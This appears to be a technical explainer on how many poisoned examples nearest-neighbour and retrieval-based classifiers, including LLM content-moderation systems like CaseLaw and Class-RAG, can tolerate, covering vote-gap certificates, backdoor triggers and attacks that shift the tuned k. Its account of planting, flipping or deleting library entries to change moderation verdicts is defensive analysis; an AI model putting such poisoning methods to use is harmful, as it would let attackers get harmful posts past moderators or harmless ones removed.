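# How many poisoned examples can nearest-neighbour and retrieval-based classifiers tolerate?

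## What is being poisoned, and how is the damage counted?

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by finding similar stored examples and using their labels. Evelyn Fix and J. L. Hodges described the method in 1951, in a report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine. A newer, related method puts the retrieved examples in a language model's prompt and has the model produce the label. Both methods depend on a store of examples that people keep adding to and correcting. Someone who plants, relabels or deletes entries in that store can change the output without altering the model. Security researchers call this data poisoning. How many entries it takes depends on the classifier, on the attacker's access and, more than one might expect, on what one counts.

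Some content moderation systems use retrieval-based classifiers. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one built at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. The system condenses a new post into a structured summary and turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then retrieves the 16 nearest precedents from a library of 40,000 moderated cases and classifies the post by a vote of their labels. When the policy changes, moderators can update the system's verdicts by relabelling the affected cases, without retraining. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) claims the same advantage for a moderation system from Meta, where edits to the library take effect within minutes to hours. An attacker with write access to the library could change verdicts just as quickly.

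### From a vote to a prompt

A moderation system might label posts "allowed" or "banned" and store all the labelled posts in a corpus. When a new post (the query) arrives, the system retrieves the 11 most similar posts from the corpus, called the retrieved set. In this example, 8 of them are labelled "allowed" and 3 are labelled "banned".

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) gives the query the most common label among the k stored examples closest to it. With k = 11, the query passes by 8 votes to 3, a vote gap of 5. A radius-nearest-neighbour classifier (rNN) instead gives a vote to every stored example within a fixed distance r of the query. If exactly these 11 posts lie within r, the result is the same. The results can differ once the corpus changes, because kNN always counts 11 votes, so a new example that gets a vote displaces another, while the number of votes in rNN can rise or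 fall. CaseLaw combines the two approaches. It takes the 16 nearest cases, but each one votes only if its similarity to the query reaches a threshold stored with that case, and a post with no qualifying precedent goes to a human.

Distance-weighted kNN gives closer examples heavier votes, such as one divided by the distance. If all 11 posts lie at distance 0.5, each weighs 2 and "allowed" wins by 16 to 6. A single banned post planted at distance 0.05 weighs 20, so "banned" then wins by at least 24 to 16, whichever post it pushes out. Under plain voting, the same planted post would at worst change the count from 8–3 to 7–4, and "allowed" would still win.

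In in-context learning, a language model labels an input using labelled examples in its prompt, without retraining. Retrieval selects those examples. *Class-RAG* works similarly, but its developers fine-tuned the model to use such examples. For each query, the model sees the two nearest safe and the two nearest unsafe examples, and the probability it gives to the word "unsafe" is the score. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which uses posts from the social network Bluesky, supplies the 10 closest posts for each label. Quotas like these make the vote gap useless as a measure. In *Class-RAG*, the labels are tied 2–2 for every query, so the answer depends on how the model interprets the texts. But the quotas also limit an attacker, because added examples labelled "safe" can displace only other safe examples.

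Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a language model's answering with retrieved documents in its prompt. The documents usually have no labels and the answer is free text, so this is a classifier only where the answer comes from a fixed list, as in a multiple-choice question. Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models*, write that case down formally. A retriever scores every stored document for its relevance to the query $x$ and passes on a set $E$. A predictor then gives each class $y$ a score $h^y(x,E)$, which becomes a probability:

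$$p(y \mid x,E) = \frac{\exp(h^y(x,E))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h^{y'}(x,E))}$$

The answer is the most probable class. Plain kNN has the same form if $h^y$ is the number of items in $E$ with label $y$. But in kNN, altering one item changes any class's score by at most one vote. A language model's scores have no such limit, so one document might have no effect or might determine the answer by itself.

### What the attacker may do

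The poisoning budget is the largest number of stored examples the attacker can add, change or remove. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) sorts attackers by how they can alter the stored examples. A replacing attacker swaps stored examples for arbitrary new ones. A label-flipping attacker changes labels but not content, roughly as a dishonest annotator could. An adding attacker only inserts examples, as could any user whose posts end up in the library, and a removing attacker only deletes them.

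The moves are not worth the same. Starting from 8 allowed and 3 banned, one move that aims to get the query banned has these effects:

| Move | kNN with k = 11 | rNN |
|---|---|---|
| Flip an allowed neighbour to "banned" | 7–4 | 7–4 |
| Replace an allowed neighbour with a banned post near the query | 7–4 | 7–4 |
| Add a banned post near the query | 7–4 if it pushes out an allowed post, 8–3 if it pushes out a banned one | 8–4 |
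| Remove an allowed neighbour | 7–4 if the next-closest post is banned, 8–3 if it is allowed | 7–3 |

Flipping a label moves one vote from one side to the other, so the gap between them shrinks by two. In rNN, adding or deleting an example shrinks it by one. Replacing an example combines a deletion and an addition, but is usually counted as one change. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the size of an attack as the number of examples in the larger of the clean and poisoned corpora, minus the number the two share. If an attacker replaces one post in a corpus of 40,000, the two corpora share 39,999, so the attack has size one.

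Gao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the query before choosing what to corrupt. This attacker, called instance-targeted, can use the whole budget on one spot in the corpus. The assumption is fairly mild for moderation, because a person who wants a particular post to get through has written that post and so knows the query.

Poisoning is different from disguising the query. Chen and colleagues disguised their test queries in eight ways, including typos, stray punctuation and split words. Replacing letters with look-alike characters lowered *Class-RAG*'s score on its main test set (the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect) from 1.000 to 0.805. The library stayed clean throughout, so this drop doesn't measure damage from poisoning.

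A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker poisons the corpus so that the classifier behaves normally on ordinary queries but gives a chosen label to any query that contains a trigger. In Jia and colleagues' experiments on images of handwritten digits, the trigger is a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the bottom right corner. In content moderation, it might be an odd string of emoji. The damage can be counted in almost the same way, by treating the query with its trigger as the query and finding how many stored examples the attacker must poison to change the vote. With a trigger, the attacker can use one batch of poisoned items for many queries they have not yet written.

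### Tolerance, certificates and certified accuracy

Tolerance is the largest poisoning budget that cannot change the output label for a given query. In the example, one flip gives 7–4, a second gives 6–5, and a third gives 5–6 and a ban, so the tolerance to flips is 2, a little under half the vote gap. Published figures can be one higher because Gao and colleagues report the smallest budget that can change the label, which here is 3. Tolerance also depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can only delete posts, rNN is tied at 3–3 after five deletions and loses the vote outright after a sixth.

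Nobody can try every possible change to a corpus of 40,000 posts, so researchers use certificates to bound the tolerance from below and successful attacks to bound it from above. A certificate is a proof that the label for a query stays the same under every attack within a stated budget. If an attack succeeds with three planted posts, the tolerance is at most two. A failed attack proves nothing, because a better one might succeed. The attack success rate is the share of targeted queries on which the system gives the attacker's chosen output. It can only provide evidence for an upper bound, so a low rate is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate.

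Tolerance and certificates do not depend on whether the label is correct. A moderation system that answers "allowed" to everything has unlimited tolerance. Certified accuracy also takes correctness into account. It is a proved lower bound on test accuracy under any attack within a stated budget. The simplest way to get such a bound is to count the test queries that the classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate. If a system labels 90 of 100 test posts correctly and 60 of those 90 have certificates for two changes, its certified accuracy at a budget of two is 60%.

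Counting query by query has a hidden generosity towards the attacker, who gets a fresh budget each time. Jia and colleagues define the quantity for one poisoned corpus that has to serve for the whole test set:

$$CA(e) = \min_{D^*} \; \frac{\text{test queries that the classifier labels correctly when it uses } D^*}{\text{all test queries}}$$

where $D^*$ ranges over every corpus within $e$ changes of the clean one. They give the case of two queries, both correct before the attack, where the attacker can afford to break either but not both. Separate certificates yield a certified accuracy of 0, while the true worst case is one half. Which count is appropriate depends on the threat. If every post has its own author trying to get it through, each with a separate budget and a separate moment to attack, the query-by-query count is the honest one. For a single attacker who poisons the library once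 and leaves it, the shared count is closer to the facts.

### A label cannot run to infinity

Statisticians had a measure for this kind of damage long before anyone poisoned a moderation library. The breakdown point of an estimate is, loosely, the smallest share of bad data that lets an attacker do whatever they like with it. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state it as follows, for an estimator $T$ and a sample $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ values:

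$$\text{breakdown point} = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{k : \sup_{\mathbf{y}} D\big(T(\mathbf{x}),T(\mathbf{y})\big) = \infty\Big\}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ runs over all samples that differ from $\mathbf{x}$ in at most $k$ values, and $D$ is a distance between estimates. The breakdown point is the smallest number of altered values that can move the estimate arbitrarily far, divided by $n$. For the mean it is $1/n$, because a single value, if large enough, can move the average any distance. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$ for the median. With 11 numbers, the breakdown point is 1/11 for the mean and 6/11 for the median, whatever the numbers are.

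This definition does not suit labels. "Allowed" and "banned" are a finite distance apart, so the infinity condition is never met and, read literally, the definition implies that no classifier can break down. The natural fix is to use the smallest corrupted fraction that changes the label. Statistics has a precedent for this. *Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations* reports that earlier definitions specify a critical region, and breakdown occurs when the estimate, or the objective function behind it, enters that region. For a classifier, the region would be every label other than the one it gives with clean data.

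The drawback of this repair is that the answer now depends on how strongly the clean items agree. To change the majority among 11 neighbours, an attacker must flip 6 labels if the clean vote is 11–0, 3 if it is 8–3, and only 1 if it is 6–5. The first fraction, 6/11, is the same as the median's, because the majority vote of 11 posts is the median of 11 numbers when "allowed" is written as 0 and "banned" as 1. In the classical definition, bad values must be able to push that median past every bound, whereas changing a label only requires moving it from 0 to 1, which takes fewer flips when the clean values are already split.

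In the classical theory, too, the breakdown point can depend on the sample. Davies and Gather give a sample of 11 measurements in which the value 1.3 occurs five times. The median absolute deviation, a standard measure of spread, has a breakdown point of only 1/11 for this sample, because changing one more value to 1.3 makes a majority of the values identical and the estimated spread becomes zero. Statisticians by convention treat an estimate of zero spread as breakdown. With no repeated values, the estimator's breakdown point is 5/11.

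### Eleven posts or forty thousand

The figure of 3/11 refers to the retrieved set. If the 11 posts come from a corpus of 40,000, the same three flips corrupt 0.0075% of the corpus. Two papers can therefore report the same attack as 27% corruption and as less than 0.01%, and both be correct.

In plain kNN and rNN, each poisoned example corrupts at most one vote for a given query, as Jia and colleagues point out. Three poisoned examples in the corpus can therefore corrupt at most three of the neighbours' votes, and may well corrupt fewer. If 400 of the 40,000 posts (1%) are mislabelled at random, a set of 11 neighbours will contain 0.11 wrong labels on average. Three flipped labels among a query's neighbours do more harm to that query than 400 random flips across the corpus. For an attacker who has to add posts, the main difficulty is getting them retrieved.

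Quality control tends to use the corpus count. In *CaseLaw*, moderators check a sample from each batch of logged cases, and the batch becomes eligible for the library if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. This is a sensible rule against careless labelling, but a batch of 1,000 cases with 50 wrong labels is right at the 95% threshold. If nine of those 50 are among a query's 16 nearest precedents and clear their similarity thresholds, they are enough to outvote the other seven.

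## How many corrupted neighbours change a majority vote?

If a query's neighbours vote 8 "allowed" to 3 "banned", flipping three of the "allowed" labels changes the result to "banned", but flipping two does not. Jia and colleagues generalise this count into a certificate for kNN and rNN. The certificate covers any mixture of added, removed and altered examples, and computing it requires only the query's vote totals.

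### The vote-gap theorem

Let $a$ be the winning label, with $s_a$ votes, and $b$ the runner-up, with $s_b$. The attacker makes at most $e$ changes to the corpus, with a replacement counted as one. The classifier is certain to keep the label $a$ if

$$e \le \left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b + t}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

The brackets round up to a whole number. The tie term $t$ is 1 if a tie between $a$ and $b$ goes to $a$, and 0 if it goes to $b$. If the vote is 8 to 3, the gap is 5 and the formula gives 2 for either value of $t$.

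The proof starts from the fact that $e$ changes can remove at most $e$ of the original neighbours from the vote. In kNN, if the attacker deletes a neighbour and plants an example near the query, the planted example takes the deleted neighbour's place, so only one original neighbour is lost. In general, the number of original neighbours lost is the larger of the number deleted and the number of examples planted, and neither can exceed $e$.

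So $a$ loses at most $e$ votes and $b$ gains at most $e$. If $s_a^*$ and $s_b^*$ are the totals after the attack, then

$$s_a^* - s_b^* \ge s_a - s_b - 2e$$

As long as $e$ stays within the bound, the right-hand side is above zero when ties go to $b$ and at least zero when ties go to $a$, so $a$ wins in both cases. The same inequality holds for rNN, where the attacker can delete at most $e$ votes and add at most $e$. A third label cannot beat $a$ at a smaller $e$ than $b$ can. It has at most as many votes as $b$, and if it has fewer, the difference of at least one vote offsets any advantage the tie rule gives it.

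The formula gives the exact tolerance against an attacker who can flip labels, because each flip shrinks the gap by two votes, the most the proof allows. The same is true for an attacker who can replace examples and knows the query.

The certificate also applies to a corpus that may already be poisoned, which matters because moderators seldom have one they know to be clean. The number of changes between two corpora is the same in both directions. If the current corpus gives a query a certified tolerance of 2, and attackers have made no more than two changes, then the clean corpus would have produced the same label. If they have made twenty, the certificate can't guarantee this, because the attackers may have created the vote gap themselves.

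The proof assumes an exact search for neighbours. Large vector databases often use approximate search, where inserting one item can change the search path and replace several neighbours at once. The certificate does not cover this case. The proof also assumes that $k$ is fixed in advance. If the system tunes $k$ on the same corpus, poisoned examples can influence the choice.

### What to do about ties

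Ties can also occur between neighbours, when several posts lie at the same distance from the query but only some of them fit among the $k$. Such ties are usually broken at random, but then the neighbours chosen before and after poisoning could differ in many places by chance alone, and the first step of the proof fails. Jia and colleagues instead put all examples in a fixed order and choose the higher-ranked ones. The order of two clean examples must not depend on anything the attacker adds, which rules out, for instance, ranking posts by how many stored posts share their label.

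One ranking that works uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any content into a practically unique number. The paper suggests hashing each example together with its label. An attacker could try thousands of slightly different posts until one hashes to a high rank, but this would not weaken the certificate, because the proof already assumes that every poisoned example is among the neighbours.

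For labels, too, a fixed ranking settles ties. The ranking affects the tolerance only when the gap is even, and then by exactly one example. If 10 neighbours split 7 to 3, two flips make it 5–5, so the tolerance is 2 if ties go to the original winner and 1 if they go to the runner-up. With two labels and an odd $k$, ties cannot happen. With an even $k$, the system's designer chooses how to break them. Breaking ties towards "banned" can mean that an attacker needs one fewer corrupted post to get a harmless post removed and one more to get a harmful post through.

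### A ceiling that ignores the size of the corpus

The gap in kNN can never be larger than $k$, so even unanimous neighbours give limited protection:

| Neighbours, all with the same label | Tolerance if ties go against the winner | Tolerance if ties go to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 7 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 2,499 | 2,500 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the corpus. If a moderation library grows from 40,000 cases to 4 million and $k$ stays at 5, three well-placed flips are still enough to change the verdict on any single query. The share of the corpus that an attacker must corrupt therefore falls by a factor of 100.

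In rNN, the number of voters can grow with the corpus. If the corpus becomes a hundred times denser around the query and the vote proportions stay the same, 8 votes to 3 become 800 to 300, and the certified tolerance rises from 2 to at least 249. But rNN is vulnerable where posts are sparse. If no stored post is within distance $r$, every label has zero votes, so the tie rule determines the result and a single planted post can change it. By contrast, kNN always has $k$ voters, however far away they are.

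### Attackers who can only add or only remove

Against an attacker who can only add examples, the certificate can be far too pessimistic for kNN. Suppose $k = 5$ and the clean vote is 3 to 2 for $a$. The gap is 1 and the certified tolerance is 0. The true tolerance to additions depends on the order of the neighbours, listed here from nearest to farthest:

| $b$ examples planted next to the query | Clean order a, a, a, b, b | Clean order b, b, a, a, a |
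|---|---|---|
| 0 | a, a, a, b, b: label a | b, b, a, a, a: label a |
| 1 | b, a, a, a, b: label a | b, b, b, a, a: label b |
| 2 | b, b, a, a, a: label a | |
| 3 | b, b, b, a, a: label b | |

When the two $b$ neighbours are the farthest, the first two planted examples replace them and the vote stays at 3 to 2. The third displaces an $a$ and changes the label. When the $b$ neighbours are the nearest, the first planted example displaces an $a$ and changes the label. Both queries have the same vote totals, so any formula that uses only the totals gives the same result for both.

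In the example with 11 posts, the vote tolerates 2 additions if the three banned posts are the closest to the query and 5 if they are the farthest. A unanimous vote of 11 also tolerates 5, because when the banned posts are the farthest, the first three additions only replace them. A good embedding would likely place most minority labels among the farthest neighbours, so for many queries the certificate probably understates how many additions kNN can tolerate.

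Deletions have a similar complication, since they bring in posts from outside the retrieved set. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) shows that only the $k + n$ nearest examples matter, because an attacker who deletes at most $n$ examples can bring in at most the next $n$. The worst attack deletes $n$ of those that carry the winning label. For three deletions in the running example, the 14 nearest posts matter. If the three just outside the retrieved set are all banned, the 14 consist of 8 allowed and 6 banned posts, and deleting three allowed posts leaves a vote of 5 to 6 and a ban. If those three are all allowed, the same deletions reduce 11 to 3 to 8 to 3, which matches the original vote.

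The ceiling of about half of $k$ therefore does not apply to deletions. If 400 of the 403 nearest posts are allowed, an attacker can delete 392 of those 400 and the vote is still 8 to 3. A larger corpus does help against deletions, provided the new posts are clean and close to the post being classified.

In rNN, where each addition or deletion shrinks the gap by only one, the tolerance to either is almost the whole gap, about twice what the certificate gives. The order of the neighbours makes no difference. These are the true tolerances for 8 allowed posts and 3 banned ones:

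| Attacker | kNN with k = 11 | rNN |
|---|---|---|
| Flips labels or replaces examples | 2 | 2 |
| Only adds examples | 2 to 5, depending on where the banned posts lie | 4 or 5, depending on the tie rule |
| Only removes examples | 2 or more, depending on the next-closest posts | 4 or 5, depending on the tie rule |

### Stored examples against trained voters

When Jia and colleagues published the certificate, the strongest certified defences also used a majority vote, but among trained classifiers. In bagging, each classifier is trained on a random subsample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that such a vote tolerates poisoning whatever the type of classifier. Because bagging draws examples with replacement and independently for each subsample, one poisoned example can land in several subsamples and corrupt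 all the classifiers trained on them.

The condition for bagging closely resembles the vote-gap theorem. Suppose the corpus has $n$ examples, each subsample has $m$, and the attacker alters $e$ of the $n$. A subsample avoids every altered example with probability $(1 - e/n)^m$. The proof treats all other subsamples as lost, with votes that can move from $a$ to $b$, so the label is safe if the gap, as a share of all votes, satisfies

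$$\text{gap} > 2\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{e}{n}\right)^m\right)$$

apart from a tiny rounding term. For 60,000 images, subsamples of 20 and 1,000 altered images, the gap must exceed 57.1% of the vote. The corresponding conditions for attackers with only one kind of move work out at 39.2% for 1,000 insertions and 28.5% for 1,000 deletions.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the same kind of vote, but its voters are classifiers trained on separate partitions of the corpus. A hash of each example's content determines its partition, so adding or deleting an example affects only one voter. Altering an example can affect two, because its new content may hash to a different partition, in which case one classifier loses the original and another receives the altered version.

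Voters of this kind each need training data, which limits how many there can be. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so splitting it into 1,200 partitions leaves 50 images per network. Each network alone classified about 77% of test images correctly, but the vote reached 95.85%, and the median certificate covered 448 insertions or deletions. With 3,000 partitions of 20 images, a single network classified about half the test images correctly, the vote reached 93.36%, and the median certificate rose to 509. CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, was much harder. With 50 partitions, accuracy was 70.16% and the median certificate covered nine insertions or deletions.

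A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids this trade-off because its voters are the stored examples, which need no training. Jia and colleagues ran kNN with $k = 5{,}000$ on both datasets, which is close to the number of training images per class (about 6,000 in MNIST and exactly 5,000 in CIFAR-10). Such a large $k$ reduces accuracy on clean data to some extent. For rNN they used a radius of 4 on MNIST and 20 or 21 on CIFAR-10. They compared images by histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a fixed method that summarises the directions of edges in each part of an image. To keep the comparison fair, they tuned rNN, bagging and DPA so that their accuracy without an attack was roughly the same as kNN's.

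On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples (1.7% of the training set), rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than DPA's. The authors say rNN did better because one poisoned example can corrupt several voters in bagging and DPA, and because only rNN allowed them to certify several test queries jointly, against one shared poisoning budget.

The number of corrupted voters means little without the total number of voters. Using the settings from the MNIST comparison, one can work out the share of the vote that 1,000 altered examples can corrupt:

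| Method | Voters | Share of votes open to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 5,000 stored images | 20% |
| Bagging | classifiers trained on random subsamples of 20 images | 28.5% |
| DPA | 2,500 classifiers trained on separate partitions | 80% |

Corrupting more than half the voters can always change a majority vote, so DPA at this setting cannot certify any query against more than about 625 altered examples, and its certified accuracy at 1,000 must be zero. rNN's reported 40.8% lead over DPA must therefore be in percentage points and equal rNN's entire certified accuracy, which puts bagging at about 18%.

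Much of rNN's lead comes from joint certification, which reportedly added 15.1 points at this budget. Certifying each query separately would leave rNN at roughly 26%, about 8 points ahead of bagging. DPA would also do better against an attacker who can only insert examples, because 1,000 insertions corrupt at most 1,000 of its 2,500 voters. Nearest neighbours still won this comparison, but by less than the headline figures suggest and on one of the easiest image datasets.

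Certificates for kNN and rNN also hold with certainty and take less computation than those for bagging, because certifying a query only requires finding its neighbours and counting their labels. The bagging certificates rely on vote shares estimated from 1,000 trained classifiers, so they hold with 99.9% confidence. With this procedure, bagging certified 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 poisoned examples.

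### Better features, if they are clean

On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues replaced HOG features with those from CLIP, a model already trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. This raised the certified accuracy of kNN at 500 poisoned examples by 43.0 points, with the same formula and $k$ still at 5,000. CLIP places images of the same kind closer together than HOG does, so the neighbours agree more often and the gaps between vote counts widen.

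This result assumes that nobody has poisoned CLIP. The authors avoided pretrained models in their main experiments for that reason. The proof needs the distance between the query and each clean example to stay the same whatever the attacker does. HOG guarantees this because it is a fixed calculation on a single image. But if the attacker can poison an extractor's training data, one poisoned image could shift every distance a little and change many neighbours at once. Similarly, if a moderation library's operators retrain the embedding model on logged posts, the vote-gap certificate no longer covers attacks through those posts.

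Levine and Feizi had seen a similar jump with a weaker attacker, who can flip labels but cannot change the images. A system can then safely learn its features from all the unlabelled images and use the labels only for the vote. With 1,000 partitions, their method for this setting certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 label flips, at a clean accuracy of 89.02%. The general version of the method, which has to learn everything inside each partition, certified against nine insertions or deletions.

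### What later certified defences report

rNN soon lost its advantage in joint certification. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes the largest number of test predictions that a single poisoned corpus can change under bagging. It also replaces the random subsampling with a fixed, hash-based scheme that limits how many voters any one example can affect.

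A defense can still be strong when each example reaches several voters. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA by increasing the number of classifiers and giving each example to several of them, and it obtains stronger certificates than DPA. This fits the arithmetic above, where the share of the vote that an example can corrupt matters more than the number of voters it reaches.

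*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, the best defence can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to $N/n$ in a training set of $N$, but no more. If this is true, DPA and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible tolerance, provided they use the most data-efficient base learner. kNN with a fixed $k$ falls further behind the conjectured limit as the corpus grows, because its tolerance to replacements stays below about half of $k$ while $N/n$ keeps rising.

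All these certificates let the attacker change a poisoned example into anything. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, instead limit how far the attacker can move each example. They combine bagging with random noise on the features, which can mask small alterations. When each altered MNIST image had to stay within a Euclidean distance of 1 from the original, they could certify predictions against substantially more poisoned images than plain bagging could. At a limit of 2, the advantage almost disappeared. Their attacker can alter examples but cannot insert or delete them, so the result has little bearing on a library to which strangers can add posts.

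Certificates for trained voters can also be slow to compute. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) puts the time for an ensemble of 3,000 DPA models on MNIST at about 20 hours. Its own method takes a few seconds and bounds how far a limited number of label flips could move a single model's parameters during training. The bounds become loose with more than two classes, so the authors first compressed the images to 32 numbers each. Even then, they claim an advantage over randomised smoothing, an older method that averages over random label flips, only when few labels are flipped.

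The largest recent gains against label flips come from dropping the assumption that a single corrupted training example is enough to change a voter's answer. Bagging and DPA certificates make this assumption, which suits kNN, where a flipped label flips a vote, but few other voters. A network trained on 5,000 images may need dozens of flips before it changes its answer. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flips it takes to move each voter to each other label, then find the fewest total flips that change the majority. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten partitions and 173 with a thousand. On MNIST, it was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. These voters were strongly regularised, meaning that their training penalised close fitting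 to individual examples. With weak regularisation, more partitions gave larger certificates.

They then did away with the partitions and certified a single, very wide network trained on the whole dataset. With strong enough regularisation, and with the two labels written as $+1$ and $-1$, its prediction for a query $x$ reduces to

$$\text{sign}\left(\sum_{i} y_i\, Q(x, x_i)\right)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training example $x_i$ and $Q(x, x_i)$ measures how similar the network finds it to the query. This is a nearest-neighbour vote in all but name. Every stored example votes, and the more similar ones generally have heavier votes. On CIFAR-10, where the same idea extends to ten classes, the network kept a non-trivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 voters could certify nothing beyond 500, which is half its voters.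 The new certificate covers label flips only, and it is exact only in the limit of infinite width. For two labels, finding the tolerance takes little more than a sort: flip the heaviest votes for the winning label, one after another, and count how many it takes before the sign changes.

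## How can the exact tolerance be computed?

The vote-gap formula assumes a fixed k, but many systems choose k by cross-validation. They split the stored examples into groups, often ten, classify each group using the remaining groups as the corpus, and keep the value of k that makes the fewest mistakes. This process includes any poisoned items already in the corpus, so an attacker may be able to change k as well as the neighbours.

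### An attack that leaves the neighbours alone

Suppose the five posts nearest to a query are, in order of distance, allowed, allowed, banned, banned and banned. The query passes by 2 votes to 1 with k = 3 but fails by 3 to 2 with k = 5. Suppose also that the system chooses k by cross-validation, where k = 3 makes 400 mistakes and k = 5 makes 401. If an attacker plants a post in a distant part of the corpus that adds two mistakes for k = 3 and none for k = 5, the system switches to k = 5 and bans the query, even though its five nearest posts haven't changed.

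Yannan Li, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang describe this route, with the same switch from 3 to 5, in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*. They call it indirect influence, and consider the approach of Jia and colleagues unsound because it covers only poisoned items near the query. In software verification, an unsound method can approve something false. The switch from 3 to 5 can't make the vote-gap formula wrong, since a vote of 2 to 1 already has a certified tolerance of 0, but a bigger jump can. If the three nearest posts are allowed and the next four are banned, the formula certifies the label against one change at k = 3, yet adding one distant post that moves k to 7 gets the query banned.

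So the objection applies to any system that tunes k on the corpus it is meant to protect. The theorem still holds, because it assumes a fixed k, and Jia and colleagues set theirs to 5,000 in advance. An operator can do the same, or can tune k on trusted examples that outsiders cannot add to or edit, as long as the cross-validation takes both its test examples and their neighbours from the trusted set. The operator can also check every k that the tuning might pick. If they all give the same label, and poisoning within the budget cannot change that label at any of them, the attacker cannot change it by influencing k.

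### From 410,000 subsets to a short list

Li, Wang and Wang assume that an attacker has added at most n of the items in the corpus. They count a label as robust if removing any n or fewer items, and retuning k each time, would not change it. Checking every possible removal is impractical for all but tiny corpora. They use 135 training examples from Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and there are about 410,000 ways to remove up to three of them. With a limit of two hours per query, the exhaustive check determined whether the label was robust for only 1 of 15 test flowers. On MNIST's 60,000 images, tuning k just once may take 30 minutes.

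Their program begins with a quick test. For every candidate k, it makes the worst possible deletions by removing n items with the winning label from the k + n nearest. If the same label wins for every k, and still wins after these deletions, the program certifies the query without cross-validation, often in less than a second. The test is hard to pass. When k = 1 is a candidate, a single item with a different label among the n + 1 nearest is enough to fail it, because deleting the others would make that item the nearest neighbour. With a budget of 180, the 181 nearest items must then all have the same label.

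If the quick test fails, the program narrows the search by finding, for each candidate k, the smallest number m of removals near the query that would overturn the label at that k. Allowing more removals never makes the label harder to overturn, so the program can find m by binary search, which takes 8 checks for a budget of 180. If m is larger than the budget n, that k cannot produce a different label. Otherwise, any set of removals worth testing must include at least m of the k + n items nearest the query. The attacker can use the remaining removals anywhere in the corpus, for instance to change k. In the running example of 8 allowed posts and 3 banned, with the next three posts also banned, m is 3 at k = 11, so a budget of five leaves two removals for changing k.

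The program then tries the remaining subsets one at a time, retuning k and reclassifying the query for each. To save time, it records which examples each k got wrong in the original cross-validation. After a removal, it rechecks only the examples that have lost a neighbour and that the quick test cannot settle. The search stops at the first subset whose removal changes the label, and the program returns that subset as evidence. A moderator would then know which few precedents the label depends on. The program certifies the label if no removal changes it, and stops without an answer if the search reaches half an hour.

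The narrowing has no effect when m is 0, which happens when some candidate k already gives a different label with every neighbour in place, as in the example with k = 3 and k = 5. Li, Wang and Wang report that m was never 0 in their experiments, which would mean that no test label could be changed through k alone. This is surprising, because the candidates ran from 1 to a tenth of the training set, or about 6,000 on MNIST, and some digits would probably get different labels at k = 1 and k = 6,000. Whether or not that report is right, the experiments don't show how often indirect influence matters in practice.

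### What the search added

The same group had already published a method that only certifies, in *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022). According to their slides, *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2022), the method checks whether n removals could turn a correct classification into a mistake, or a mistake into a correct one, for each example in the cross-validation. This gives a lower and an upper limit on the error of each k. If the lowest possible error of one k is above the highest possible error of another, tuning can never select it, so the method discards it and checks the label at the remaining values of k.

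*Systematic Testing* compares three methods on six datasets. Its own program can certify a label or falsify it, meaning that it finds a removal that changes the label. The other two can only certify:

| Dataset (training examples) | Budget | Certified by the new program | Falsified by the new program | Certified by the 2022 method | Certified by the vote-gap formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (135) | 3 | 86.6% | 6.7% | 73.3% | 0% |
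| Digits (1,617) | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 80.6% | 0% |
| HAR, phone motion data (9,784) | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% | 71.7% | 0% |
| Letter (18,999) | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 5.5% | 0% |
| MNIST (60,000) | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 36.0% | 10.0% |

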